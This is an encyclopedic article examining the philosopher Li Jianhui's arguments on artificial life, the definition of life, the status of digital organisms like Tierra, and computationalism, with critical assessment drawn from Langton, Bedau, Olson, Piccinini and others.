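# Li Jianhui on artificial life, machine consciousness and machine ethics

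## Li Jianhui and the questions raised by artificial life, 1999–2004

Li Jianhui (李建会, born 1964) is a Chinese philosopher of science who writes on life, mind and computation. Since about 2000, much of this writing has been about artificial life, the study and making of systems in software, hardware or chemistry that behave like living things. The field was little more than a decade old when Li took it up. It gave practical importance to the old question of whether being alive depends on an organism's material or only on how its parts work together.

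Li studied philosophy at Jilin University from 1983 to 1987 and then at Beijing Normal University until 1990, according to his Beijing Normal University faculty page, *LI Jianhui*. He returned to Beijing Normal as a lecturer in 1992, began a doctorate at Peking University in 1999, finished it in 2002 and became a full professor in 2005. In December 2016 he also became academic registrar of United International College in Zhuhai, a joint institution with Hong Kong Baptist University. His books on artificial life are *Towards Computationalism* (2004) and *Digital Genesis* (2006). *Computationalism: A New View of World* (2012) and *Computationalism and Its Main Difficulties* (2016) cover computationalism more broadly, as the view that life, mind and the whole universe are fundamentally computation. *Companion with Goodness* (2013) is about the ethics of science, while *Formalization of Mind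 and Its Challenges* (2017) and *Transcranial Theory of Cognition* (2018) are about the mind.

### From self-reproducing machines to a new field

In *人工生命* ("Artificial Life"), an introduction published under his byline in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, Li (2001) traces the field to two mathematicians. Alan Turing showed in the early 1950s that fairly simple chemical processes can produce new order in uniform tissue. John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need in order to copy itself.

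Von Neumann began with a thought experiment, which the computer scientist Christopher Langton describes in *Artificial Life*. A machine floats on a pond among loose machine parts. Given a description of any machine, it finds the parts and builds that machine. Given a description of itself, it builds a second builder, but the offspring has no description and so cannot build a third. Von Neumann therefore added a copier, which copies the description and attaches the copy to the offspring. The machine uses the description both as instructions to follow and as data to copy. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in the same two ways. To eliminate the pond and the parts, von Neumann rebuilt the design in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell changes state by a fixed rule that depends on its neighbours. Each cell in his automaton could be in one of 29 states.

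John Conway's Game of Life, which Li dates to 1970, needs only two states, live and dead. The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Artificial Life*, a survey of the field, gives the rules. Each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. All cells change at the same moment. Take a row of three live cells (#) on an otherwise dead grid:

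```
 start        step 1       step 2

. . . . .    . . . . .    . . . . .
. . . . .    . . # . .    . . . . .
. # # # .    . . # . .    . # # # .
. . . . .    . . # . .    . . . . .
. . . . .    . . . . .    . . . . .
```

At the start, each end cell has one live neighbour, the middle cell, so both ends die. The middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells directly above and below the middle each touch all three live cells, so both become live. No other dead cell touches more than two, so the row becomes a column. By the same reasoning, the second step turns the column back into a row. The pattern, called a "blinker", keeps flipping for ever, though neither rule refers to rows, columns or flipping.

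Other patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid, and enough of them can carry the signals needed to build a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer able to carry out any computation. In the 1980s Stephen Wolfram surveyed cellular automata and found four kinds of behaviour: they settle into uniformity, repeat in cycles, become chaotic, or produce lasting local structures, some of which move. Langton then defined a number, λ, that measures how active an automaton is. At low λ the grid settles into a stable pattern, and at high λ it becomes disordered. In between, at what Langton called the edge of chaos, it is stable enough to store information and changeable enough to transmit it. Langton guessed that life or intelligence begins there, and Li rightly called the guess bold.

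Langton brought the scattered researchers together at *An Interdisciplinary Workshop on the Synthesis and Simulation of Living Systems*, held in Los Alamos, New Mexico, from 21 to 25 September 1987. About 160 people attended. Li later wrote that many of them were philosophers, which looks like an exaggeration. In his report on the workshop in *Whole Earth Review* the next spring, Langton listed computer scientists, biologists, physicists and anthropologists. Yaeger (1987) went through the programme talk by talk in *Notes on the Artificial Life Conference at Los Alamos, NM* and identified no speaker as a philosopher, though one talk was about ethics. Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, Elliott Sober and Margaret Boden did write about the field afterwards.

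### Five ideas from Langton

Langton's introduction to the workshop's proceedings served as the field's manifesto. Li (2003), in *人工生命对哲学的挑战* ("The Challenge of Artificial Life to Philosophy"), summarizes it in five ideas. Two years earlier, he had listed seven ideas, drawn from Langton and Claus Emmeche, a Danish theoretical biologist and philosopher of science. He ended that earlier account by predicting that truly living artificial life would one day appear.

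Artificial life uses bottom-up synthesis. Biologists have mostly taken organisms apart, into organs, cells and the structures inside cells, whereas researchers in artificial life put simple parts together and watch for lifelike behaviour. They write rules for small units and for how neighbouring units interact, but none for the whole. Li contrasts this with the practice then dominant in artificial intelligence, where programmers specified the overall behaviour in advance and divided it into smaller and smaller subroutines, down to machine language.

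The most philosophical idea is that form matters more than matter. Li reports that life needs some matter, but that a process or form of organisation makes it life. On this view, one can abstract the logic of the process from the matter, and anyone who implements the same logic in another material has made another kind of life. This is functionalism about life, which holds that being alive depends on what the parts do, whatever they are made of. Langton also had a scientific motive. All known organisms share one ancestry and one carbon chemistry, and nobody can tell from a single example which features are essential to life and which are accidents of history on Earth. He therefore wanted to study "life-as-it-could-be" alongside "life-as-we-know-it".

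Von Neumann had already acknowledged that anyone who takes the parts of the automaton as given has "thrown half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half, because the theory no longer explains how real molecules could make up such parts. Langton answered that which half matters more depends on the question, and that someone who wants to know how lifelike behaviour arises from simple interactions has kept the interesting half. That seems right as a defence of a research programme, but it does not show that a system with the right logic and none of the chemistry would be alive.

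A conventional computer takes one logical step at a time. Artificial life uses parallel processing, copying the way nerve cells work simultaneously and birds in a flock turn together.

Li defines emergence as the appearance of striking properties of a whole when many fairly simple units interact in a complex, nonlinear way. His 2001 article had made the stronger claim that nobody can deduce the system's behaviour from its rules. Bedau is more careful and separates three meanings of the word. A property may be emergent because the whole has it and the parts do not, which is true of nearly everything (water is transparent, though single molecules are not). It may be emergent because it has causal powers that no account of the parts could explain, an idea for which Bedau finds little scientific use. Or it may follow from the parts and rules, but only by running the process step by step. Models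 of artificial life fit this last meaning, but the blinker does not, since after two steps anyone can say what it will look like after a million. Bedau adds that this sort of emergence seems to concern what we can know more than what there is, which partly answers a question Li leaves open in 2003, whether emergence is objective or subjective.

Li's last idea is that "artificial" describes the chips and rules, which people design, but not the behaviour, which belongs to the system. His example is Craig Reynolds's flocking program, whose simulated birds, or "boids", form flocks that nobody drew. From this Langton concluded that well-organised artificial parts would support processes as real as natural ones, and that artificial life would then be genuine life. Li omits relevant evidence from the workshop itself. Yaeger noted that in the evolving systems on show, including Richard Dawkins's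 "biomorphs", the programmer had to specify in advance every available gene and how it would be expressed, and that nobody present could suggest a truly open-ended alternative. The behaviour was therefore the system's own only within limits that a person had set. Langton also became more cautious. In *A New Definition of Artificial Life*, written about a decade after the workshop, he grants that something that reproduces, grows and responds is not necessarily alive, just as a black object is not necessarily a raven.

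### Three ways to build, six groups of questions

Li distinguishes three routes to artificial life, in principle, by what the builder works with. Software gives virtual or digital life, which runs inside a computer and appears on a screen. Hardware gives robots, such as those of Rodney Brooks, that act in the physical world. "Wetware" means putting biological molecules together in a test tube. Li reports that some people refuse to count this last route, because it mostly alters existing organisms by genetic engineering instead of starting from scratch, and he concludes that artificial life is in practice mainly a branch of computer science. The objection doesn't apply to a cell that someone assembled from loose molecules, which on Langton's own principle ought to qualify as readily as a program. Langton preferred computers largely because biomolecules are tiny and handling them takes rooms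 of equipment and a large staff. He also thought that life made in a test tube would add little to what biologists already know about the range of possible life.

The questions that Li then puts to philosophy fall into six groups:

- whether artificial life is real life or only a simulation of it, what the essence of life is, and what kind of existence digital organisms have;
- whether intelligence must rest on life, and whether artificial intelligence is therefore a part of artificial life;
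- whether computer experiments are scientific experiments, whether complexity always comes from simplicity, and how computational explanations relate to the dynamical ones in biology;
- which ethical and legal rules should govern the making and treatment of such systems;
- whether a field that studies things its own researchers have made is a science, and of what sort;
- why the field arose when it did, and whether its texts carry traces of sexism or racism, given that nearly all its scientists were men.

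This is a research agenda, and Li answers little of it in the article. He says that the literature so far had dealt with separate problems and that no systematic book existed. *Philosophy of Artificial Life* (Li, 2006), an English summary of the book *Towards Computationalism*, presents that book as the first to fill the gap. The summary also attributes to the field the view that the essence of life is computation, which Langton had warned against. He wrote that if life does come to computers, it will be because people can organise them so that they become alive, and not because life "is" a computation.

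In *計算機仿真實驗* ("Computer Simulation Experiments"), Li (2001) had already endorsed the view of John Casti and others that simulation is the greatest change in scientific method since Galileo's controlled experiments, because it lets researchers experiment on galaxies, climates and economies that they could never manipulate directly. His best example is a virtual cell with 127 genes, built by Masaru Tomita's group at Keio University in Japan. When the group cut off the cell's glucose, its level of ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, rose briefly before it fell. Tomita guessed that this happened because the early steps of making ATP also consume some of it. Without glucose, that consumption stops, while the later steps briefly keep producing ATP.

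Li says that such results give clues for experiments on living cells. This claim is sensible, but much weaker than the comparison with Galileo, since those experiments still have to confirm the guess. He is less guarded about an artificial stock market that Brian Arthur and John Holland conceived in 1987, which he says exchanges can use to test whether new trading rules work. The simulation can test the rules only on simulated traders, and it cannot establish whether real traders behave in the same way.

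### Order without a leader

Li (2004), in *現代科學中的非中心化思維* ("Decentralised Thinking in Modern Science"), draws a general lesson from the methods of artificial life. People who see a neat honeycomb, a column of ants or a well-supplied city tend to assume that somebody is in charge. Li calls this centralised thinking. He grants that it has a basis, because many things do have a controller and human society is full of hierarchies, but objects that people have relied on it almost exclusively. Much of the argument comes from Mitchel Resnick of the MIT Media Laboratory, whom Li cites. Resnick (1994), in *Learning About Life*, calls this habit "the centralized mindset" and illustrates it with several of the cases Li uses, including William Paley's inference from a watch to a watchmaker.

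Reynolds's boids are the first of Li's three simulations. Each boid follows three rules: keep a minimum distance from other objects, match the speed of nearby boids, and move towards the centre of the nearby group. When scattered at random over the screen, the boids gather into a flock, split to pass an obstacle and rejoin on the far side. Li concludes that real flocks have no leader either, and that the bird in front merely happens to be there. This goes further than the evidence supports. The program proves that a flock does not need a leader, but a real flock with a leader might look the same from the ground.

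Slime mould is a better example because it involves real organisms. Slime-mould cells cluster at one stage of their lives, and biologists long believed that special "founder" cells summoned the others. In 1970 Evelyn Keller and Lee Segel showed how identical cells could cluster without a founder. Other researchers kept assuming founders until further work by Cohen and Hagan in the early 1980s began to change their minds. This preference for a leader, even with a workable alternative in print, is the bias Li describes. Li puts the delay at "several decades", but Resnick puts it at one.

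In Li's second simulation, termites gather their dead into piles. A termite that bumps into a corpse picks it up, and a termite already carrying one puts it down on meeting another. Li credits the result to a 1990 simulation by Jean-Louis Deneubourg, but the two rules match those that Resnick and a high-school student wrote for termites collecting wood chips. Resnick and the student put 1,000 termites and 2,000 chips on a grid of 128 by 128 squares. After 2,000 steps there were about 100 piles, averaging 15 chips, and after 20,000 steps there were 34, averaging 44. A pile can grow or shrink, but once the termites have emptied a spot they never drop a chip there again, so the number of piles can only go down. Li describes the process as ending in a single heap, which Resnick's run was moving toward but had not reached.

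The model of foraging ants is more elaborate. Each ant is searching, attracted, tracking or carrying food. A searching ant wanders at random until it finds food or a trace of scent. Above a low threshold of scent it becomes attracted and moves to where the scent is strongest, and above a higher threshold it starts tracking and keeps to its heading. An ant that finds food while searching or tracking carries it home, laying scent on the way, and then searches again. If the scent fades, attracted and tracking ants go back to searching. At first the ants spread evenly over the food sources, but more ants on a trail lay more scent, and eventually they all work on one source. No ant directs the others, but the carriers find their way home by a scent that the programmer placed around the nest. Li repeats Resnick's warning that people explain patterns either by a leader or by a "seed", some unevenness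 already present in the surroundings, although the nest scent in his own model is such a seed.

Li draws lessons from these cases that are close to his list from Langton: build from the bottom up, begin with local interactions under simple rules, let the units act at the same time, and treat the behaviour of the whole as something that grows and emerges. He adds that a system with no centre is robust, because the failure of a few units does not stop the rest. In a single sentence, with no simulation to support it, he also extends the lesson to economics, treating central planning as the typical product of centralised thinking and saying that a spontaneous market can show order too.

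## Whether digital organisms can be alive, 2002–2019

Li's research began with the question of whether artificial life is real life or only a simulation of it. Strong artificial life is the claim that some artificial systems are, or could become, alive. Weak artificial life is the claim that they only simulate life, even if biologists can learn a lot from them. The publication list at Beijing Normal University includes two Chinese articles by Li on this question from 2002, "On the Possibility of Strong Artificial Life" in November and "The Ontological Status of Digital Life" in December. Chapters 6 and 7 of *Towards Computationalism* (2004) cover the same two subjects, and in 2018 Li reused the November title for a paper in English.

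According to the 2018 paper's abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers and their work, supporters of strong artificial life believe that artificial entities can be real life "in a physical or a virtual environment". The virtual case is much harder because digital life exists only as running software, while a robot or a laboratory-made cell is a physical object. Li's book is specifically about digital life.

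Li's English summary of the book and the abstracts of his papers suggest an argument with four steps:

1. Whether an artificial system is alive or only simulates life depends on what life is.
2. Life is a matter of how a system stores, copies and processes information, whatever its material.
3. A program can store, copy and process information in all the ways that life requires.
4. Therefore a program can be alive.

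In the summary, Li ties the dispute between the strong and weak claims to the definition of life, which gives the first premise. Li states the second premise only as a condition, writing that if we understand life "from an informational perspective", we would support strong artificial life. In support of the third, Li credits von Neumann with proving that the logic of self-reproduction can be separated from living things.

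Rennard (2004), in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, recounts an earlier, bolder argument that Steen Rasmussen presented at the second artificial life workshop. Rasmussen argued that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, that life is a physical process, and that there are criteria for telling living things from non-living ones, so life in a computer is possible. But these premises establish only that a computer could simulate life, which proponents of weak artificial life already accept. Li's version closes that gap. If life consists in handling information, a computer that handles information in the right way is alive and not merely simulating life. Li's argument therefore depends almost entirely on this definition of life.

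### Why life is hard to define

In *生命是什么?* ("What Is Life?", April 2003), Li divided definitions of life into two main kinds. Entity definitions roughly identify living things by what they consist of, and functional definitions by what they do. A month later, in an article on Mark Bedau's theory of life, Li explained why few people were working on the problem. Since the revolution in molecular biology, biologists had tended to find it too philosophical and philosophers had perhaps found it too scientific, so each group left it to the other.

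In *On the Definition of Life*, Li (2019) still complained that mainstream philosophers of biology had neglected the subject for many years. By then this was hard to maintain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the debate, *Life*, puts the number of competing definitions at perhaps thousands and calls the literature "vast, repetitive, and utterly inconclusive".

Most proposed definitions of life include something lifeless or exclude something alive. Defining life by energy processing includes fire, defining it by evolution includes prions (misfolded proteins that spread their shape to other proteins), and defining it by reproduction excludes mules. Rennard adds two more general obstacles. First, all known life is a single example, a problem that had worried Langton. Second, life presumably emerged by degrees from simple replicating molecules, so there must once have been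 half-living things, and any sharp boundary will be partly arbitrary.

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela tried to distinguish living from nonliving things by "autopoiesis", or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that continually rebuilds its own components and marks itself off from its surroundings. They held that any such system in physical space is alive. Rennard objects that Bénard cells, the regular circulation patterns that form in a liquid heated from below, would also count as alive under this definition.

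Bedau's own answer, "supple adaptation", starts from evolution. Living systems have an unending capacity to find new solutions to unanticipated changes. The whole evolving population is alive in the primary sense, and an individual is alive in a secondary sense, through its connection with that population. This handles awkward cases such as mules and dormant spores well, because both belong to adapting lineages, even though a mule leaves no offspring. Rennard finds it highly counter-intuitive to treat life as first of all a property of populations. Rennard also thinks that Bedau has no real answer to stasis, since the members of a species that stopped adapting for a million years would still be alive.

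The abstract of Li's May 2003 article doesn't give his verdict on Bedau. He was probably not satisfied with supple adaptation as a definition of life, since he argued for an informational definition in April 2003 and again in 2019. Under Bedau's definition, someone has to watch a digital population over time to find out whether it keeps adapting and so counts as alive, while under an informational definition this could be judged from the program's design.

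### The informational definition and Tierra

According to its abstract, *On the Definition of Life* proposes "a new information definition of life", but the abstract does not state the definition. The closest Li's book summary comes to a formula is the remark that, in artificial life, life is viewed as "a special algorithm", and it does not explain what makes the algorithm special. Anyone testing the definition therefore has to interpret it first.

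On a broad reading, life is the transmission of information. Sara Walker and Michael Lachmann took a similar approach in a June 2019 essay. The Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, says their proposal treats life as a process of transmitting information, and presents it as a way around the puzzle of viruses, which behave like living things but cannot reproduce without a host. As a full definition, this would be far too broad, since a chain letter also transmits information. A narrower reading would count something as alive only if it carries information that directs its own copying and its descendants inherit the copying errors.

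Tierra is the natural test case. Tom Ray, a rainforest specialist at the University of Delaware, wrote it in 1990, and Li had described it at length in 2001. Its "organisms" are short machine-code programs that copy themselves into free computer memory. The first one, which Ray called the ancestor, had 80 instructions, including those for producing offspring. The computer sometimes carries out an instruction incorrectly, so offspring can differ from their parents. To keep the memory from filling up, a routine called the "reaper" kills organisms once the population reaches a threshold. Every organism joins the reaper's queue at birth. Those that make errors move towards the front, while those that carry out their instructions successfully move back and live longer.

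One run had produced organisms of 1,180 different sizes from the single ancestor by the time the computer had carried out 2.56 billion instructions. Ray treated each size as a species, a loose use of the word, since programs of the same length need not resemble each other. More impressively, parasites evolved that reproduced by using other organisms' copying code, and then parasites of the parasites, and organisms immune to them. Ray had designed none of this. He announced that his creatures were alive and that creating life was quite easy.

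The table shows whether a Tierran organism meets various definitions of life, including the working definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to NASA, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution".

| Definition of life | Is a Tierran organism alive? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's working definition | No | It evolves, but it is not a chemical system |
| Autopoiesis in physical space | No | It writes copies of itself, but does not rebuild the memory chips that hold it |
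| Supple adaptation | In a secondary sense, if at all | The population must keep finding new adaptations |
| Passing on information | Yes | So is a chain letter |
| Information that directs its own copying, with inherited errors | Yes | Its instructions include the copying procedure, and mistakes pass to offspring |

The row for supple adaptation is the least certain. Li wrote in 2001 that almost every feature of natural evolution had appeared in Tierra. In the same article, he granted that a single computer's memory and processor limited what could evolve there, which was why Ray wanted to spread the system over the internet. A population that adapts only until it reaches those limits fits poorly with Bedau's "unending" capacity to adapt. But Bedau allows supple adaptation to come in degrees, so Tierra might still have a little of it.

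Whether Tierra counts as alive depends on which row's definition is used. NASA's wording excludes it with the single word "chemical", while both informational readings include it because they don't mention chemistry. An informational definition may therefore assume what Li set out to prove. Premise 2 is that the material doesn't matter, and people who doubt that software could be alive usually doubt this premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the matching point about the other side. Defining life as "carbon-based reproducing entities" would rule out silicon life by stipulation, but nobody who disagreed would have a reason to accept the definition.

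This does not make Li's argument worthless, because anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument is already committed to its conclusion. The complaint would fail if the informational definition had support that did not refer to computers, and the best such support would be explanatory. Rennard quotes Bedau's view that the best explanation of the range of phenomena that living systems show will settle the nature of life. If information processing explained better than chemistry why organisms metabolize, repair themselves and reproduce, a biologist would have grounds to accept the definition without considering Tierra.

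That support is hard to get from life on Earth, because every known organism has both the information and the chemistry, so no observation of them can separate the two. The philosopher Carol Cleland, who doubts the value of defining life at all, compares the situation with early chemistry, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Alchemists called certain strong acids "waters" because they resembled water, and only atomic theory revealed that they were different substances. On this view, people who define life today also lack the theory they need, and the informational definition is a guess about what that theory will be. Li's conditional sentence fairly states what this means for strong artificial life.

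### What a digital organism would be

Accepting the definition still leaves open what exactly is alive when Tierra runs. Li himself asked in August 2003 what ontological status Tierra's creatures would have if they were real life, and how they would relate to the real world. Ontological status is the kind of existence a thing has, such as that of a physical object, an event or an abstraction.

Li writes in his book summary that when we look at digital life as processes inside the computer, "their reality is indubitable". He also writes that the computer contains a virtual world of life, which "has the same ontological status as our real world". Rasmussen had made nearly the same claim about simulated realities in the later steps of his argument.

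The philosopher Olson (1997) had already examined both answers in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*. He complains that people who point at a pulsating image on a screen and call it alive rarely say what they are pointing at, and he finds four candidates, including these two. Li does not name Olson among those who have written on the field in the August 2003 article.

If a digital organism is an abstract pattern of information, like the program that a company copyrights as distinct from any copy of it, then it seems to be the wrong sort of thing to be alive. Living things grow, metabolize and die, but an abstract pattern never changes. Corrupting a copy of a program leaves the program itself as it was. Olson compares the mistake of calling a pattern alive to saying that the species *Elephas maximus* is alive, rather than the individual elephants.

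A digital organism might instead be a material object inside the computer. Olson thinks this is the most defensible option, despite its strangeness. An electronic process might bind bits of metal and silicon into one living thing, as metabolism binds the atoms of a bacterium. The result would be a spidery object that someone could in principle see, measure and weigh. It could move only by taking in more of the hardware or giving some up, and it would leave "a wiry corpse" when the program stopped.

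Li's claim about processes inside the computer corresponds to another of Olson's candidates, that the organism is an electronic event. Olson grants that such events are real, but so are the events in a payroll program, so being real doesn't make them organisms. He also argues that if a sufficiently complex process can be a living organism, an elephant's metabolism must be one, because nothing in a computer is more lifelike. But the metabolism happens to the elephant and, unlike the elephant, doesn't weigh five tons or have floppy ears. There would then be two living organisms, the animal and its metabolism, wherever we thought there was one.

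Li's best reply seems to be that the elephant is nothing over and above the process. Most researchers take life to be some kind of entity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, but Daniel Nicholson and John Dupré are among the exceptions. If organisms are long-lasting processes that matter flows through, as water flows through a whirlpool, then Olson has treated one thing as two. This reply also fits Langton's view, which Li reports, that life is a process or form of organisation. But Li would then have to defend a theory about what all organisms are, not just a claim about software.

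The claim about a virtual world is weaker. It matches the last candidate Olson considers, that digital organisms inhabit a separate universe with its own laws and the screen shows us pictures of it. Olson asks why the same would not be true of novels. Nobody thinks that Tolkien created a planet of rock and goblins by writing *The Hobbit*. One might answer that a program is far more specific than a novel, since it generates a definite result for any starting conditions, while Conan Doyle's stories don't settle what Sherlock Holmes would have done in a case that Doyle never wrote. Olson replies that adding detail to a description makes it less likely to be true of anything.

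A better answer to the comparison is that running a program causes physical changes. When a Tierran organism reproduces, the contents of a stretch of memory change, whereas nothing similar happens to a goblin when somebody reads about one. But those changes take place in a computer in our world, so they support Li's claim about processes without requiring a second universe. Li's stated reason for believing in that universe is that the creativity of computers has already convinced us that we can create an independent world, but this is a claim about what people believe. Li's claims about processes and the second universe are compatible only if "world" is a figure of speech for the part of the computer where Tierra's rules apply, a sense in which a game of chess also has a world.

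### Simulated fire and copied code

The best-known objection to strong artificial life is that simulating a process is different from having it. In *Levels of Functional Equivalence in Reverse Bioengineering*, Harnad allows that a computer model might capture the formal principles of life, and perhaps predict and explain life completely, but he argues that the model would be no more alive than a virtual forest fire is hot. In a passage that Olson quotes, Harnad describes such systems as symbols that we can interpret as if they were alive.

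Li's best reply begins from Ray's purpose. As Li noted in 2001, Ray wanted to create forms of life unlike any we can see, evolving in a computer as their native environment, rather than to model natural organisms, so there is no real forest for Tierra to be a false copy of. Some processes also still take place when a computer simulates them. A simulated pocket calculator gives correct sums because adding is information processing, whereas a simulated fire burns nothing. A Tierran organism likewise actually copies its code, makes errors that its descendants inherit, and competes for scarce memory. These things would happen whether or not anyone interpreted them as life. Olson also observes that treating digital organisms as physical things inside the machine would avoid Harnad's criticism, which gives Li another reason to prefer the claim about processes to the one about a virtual world.

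The reply works less well for metabolism. Rennard says that processor time represents energy in Tierra. An organism that gets no processor time stops but doesn't decay, and it can continue from the same instruction when the processor returns. A bacterium cut off from energy for long enough falls apart, because it has to keep using energy to hold itself together. Someone who thinks this constant work against decay is essential to life will say that Tierra lacks it, as the virtual fire lacks heat. To answer that, Li would need a reason to think that only chemical life needs this work, and leaving the work out of a definition of life doesn't supply that reason.

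## Computationalism as a view of life, mind and the universe, 2003–2019

Li began with the claim that life is an algorithm, then extended this computationalism to intelligence and later to the universe. According to PhilPeople, a part of his 2002 book already had "computationalism" in its heading. In January 2002 he also began a three-year project for China's Ministry of Education called "Life, Intelligence and Computation". Beijing Normal University lists the project along with two articles, "Towards Computationalism" (2003) and "From the Computational Point of View" (March 2004).

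*Towards Computationalism* came out in January 2004. In his English summary, Li writes that researchers in artificial life view the essence of life as computation, and that those in other sciences, such as artificial intelligence, computational biology and the theory of DNA computing, view the essence of intelligence in the same way. He adds that one can go further and say that algorithmic rules construct the whole world, and that "in some sense, the universe can be seen as a huge computational system". In a 2006 textbook, Li wrote that artificial life implies a computationalist worldview, and the title of the 2012 book describes computationalism as a new view of the world.

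If everything in the universe is fundamentally computation, then organisms and minds are too. The converse does not follow, because every organism could be an algorithm in a universe whose matter computes nothing, just as every novel consists of words although the paper it is printed on does not.

Li's evidence for the middle step is also weaker than it looks, because it concerns how certain sciences "view" their subjects. In DNA computing, for example, chemists encode a mathematical problem in strands of DNA and let the strands react until they yield an answer. This proves that the molecules can compute when somebody arranges them to, but it does not show whether they compute in a cell.

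### From describing to being

Li's sentence about the universe contains two claims, that algorithmic rules construct the world and that we can see the universe as a computational system. The first is about what the world is, while the second is only about how we may describe it, and Li weakens the second further with "in some sense."

Searle (2002), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, separates three questions that Li's wording conflates: whether the brain is a digital computer, whether the mind is a program, and whether a computer can simulate the brain's operations. A computer could simulate the brain's operations even if the brain were not a digital computer and the mind were not a program, just as a program can calculate where Jupiter will be next year although Jupiter itself does no calculation.

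The Church–Turing thesis does not close this gap because, even if it is true, it leaves open whether nature follows procedures. It holds that a Turing machine can compute whatever anyone could work out by following a definite procedure. *What Is Computation?* (2026) describes it as a consensus that scientists gradually reached, not as a theorem or a law of physics.

Each of Li's three claims needs its own evidence. For life, the informational definition would have to explain organisms better than chemistry does. For the mind, the Canadian cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a more exact test, which Ren Xiaoming and Hu Baoshan (2007) describe in *为认知科学的计算主义纲领辩* ("In Defence of the Computationalist Programme in Cognitive Science"). Two computers may give the same answers by different methods, so Pylyshyn compares how their use of resources depends on the input.

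Suppose one machine calculates 3 × 1,000 by adding 3 a thousand times, while another multiplies digit by digit, as children learn to do at school. Changing 1,000 to 2,000 doubles the first machine's work but hardly affects the second's. If people's reaction times followed one of these patterns across many problems, that would be evidence about the method they use, not just that a computer can imitate their answers.

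The claim about the universe is a claim in physics. Good evidence for it would be a definite rule, acting on definite states, that reproduced known physics and also predicted something the usual equations do not. Stephen Wolfram, whose survey of cellular automata Li used, has spent decades looking for such a rule. Yet Wolfram (2020), in *Computation All the Way Down*, still stated the claim conditionally: "If we learn that our universe is fundamentally computational".

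### If everything computes

The physicist Lloyd also makes Li's largest claim. In *Computational Capacity of the Universe* (2002), he starts from the principle that all physical systems register and process information. Physical laws limit how many bits a system can hold and how many elementary operations it can perform. Lloyd calculates that the universe can have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits, excluding any bits held by gravity. In *The Universe as Quantum Computer* (2013), he asks whether the universe "is in fact" a giant computer and answers that it "can be regarded as" one. Li shifts the other way, from saying that the universe can be regarded as a computer to saying that it is one.

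Critics object that "computation" explains nothing if the word applies to everything. A stone warming in the sun passes through 10, 11 and 12 degrees. We can assign the numbers 0, 1 and 2 to those temperatures and describe the warming as counting to two, or assign other numbers and describe it as a different sum. If this is computing, learning that the brain computes tells us nothing about brains.

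Unlike the stone, a calculator would also have given the right answer if somebody had pressed other keys. The philosopher David Chalmers builds on this difference in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), which he wrote in 1993. He holds that a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure, so the system must be one that would also go through the right steps for other inputs. Under this definition, even a stone may implement some very simple computation, but not every computation an observer might read into it.

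The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini defines computation more narrowly in *The Resilience of Computationalism*, as a process whose function is to produce strings of discrete states from other such strings, and possibly from internal states, by a general rule. Weather, planetary motion and digestion do not qualify, and neither does temperature regulation inside a computer.

These definitions make it hard to hold all three of Li's claims together. In Lloyd's broad sense, the universe computes, but so does a stone, and the claim about minds becomes trivial. In Piccinini's sense, the claim about minds is a hypothesis that neuroscientists could refute, but the claim about the universe looks false, because the universe as a whole has no evident function and receives no input. In *Objections to Computationalism*, Marcin Miłkowski argues that brains are probably information-processing mechanisms and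 that this claim isn't trivial. His defence of computationalism is safer than Li's, partly because it covers only brains.

Chalmers's definition would suit Li best. Under it, the claim that the universe computes would not be empty, provided that Li could say which computation the universe carries out. Nobody has yet established that, and "a huge computational system" is far too vague.

### Gödel's theorem

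The mathematical objection to computationalism comes from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system that includes elementary arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, a sentence G that amounts to "this system contains no proof of G". If the system proved G, it could also verify that proof and so prove that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G. G is therefore true, because the system contains no proof of it.

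The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, turned this against the claim about the mind:

1. Suppose that a program captures everything a mathematician can prove.
2. Some formal system F then has exactly those results as its theorems.
3. If F is consistent, F cannot prove its own sentence G.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
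5. The mathematician can therefore prove something that F cannot, which contradicts the second step.

The fourth step is the weak one. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To assert G outright, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent. But F describes all of the mathematician's own reasoning, and mathematicians make mistakes. Piccinini cites the logician Solomon Feferman among those who deny that mathematical insight refutes computationalism.

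Li states in his summary, without giving an argument, that Gödel's theorem cannot rule out digital life. He is right, and this claim is easier to defend than the matching one about minds. Bacteria and the digital organisms in Tierra reproduce without proving anything about arithmetic. The theorem would count against digital life only if being alive required something that no program can do, and Gödel's proof gives no reason to think it does.

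A related result does apply to artificial life. No program can determine, for every pair of patterns in the Game of Life, whether the first will ever turn into the second. This limits what an observer can predict, but it doesn't stop the grid from updating. If anything, the limit fits the kind of emergence that Bedau found in artificial life.

### Meaning, experience and the Chinese debate

Another set of objections is that computation leaves out meaning and experience. A program sorts symbols by their form, and the form does not seem to give them meaning, a difficulty that Li took up in 2022. It is also unclear how any amount of sorting could produce an experience of pain.

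Piccinini replies that such arguments refute only the strongest version of computationalism, that computation alone explains everything about cognition. Few people, if any, hold that version. In a weaker version, computation is a necessary and important part of explaining most cognition, and other theories must account for meaning and consciousness. Piccinini grants that computationalism can be weakened only so far, since it would no longer be interesting if it explained only a few minor processes.

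This reply creates a difficulty for Li, because if computation is the essence of intelligence, it is more than one ingredient among several. He could defend his claim about intelligence by saying that experience is not part of intelligence. But his claim about the universe would still be open to objection, because pains are part of the universe, and if no computation can produce a pain, the universe contains something besides computation. His claim about life is least affected, since a bacterium can be alive without understanding or feeling anything.

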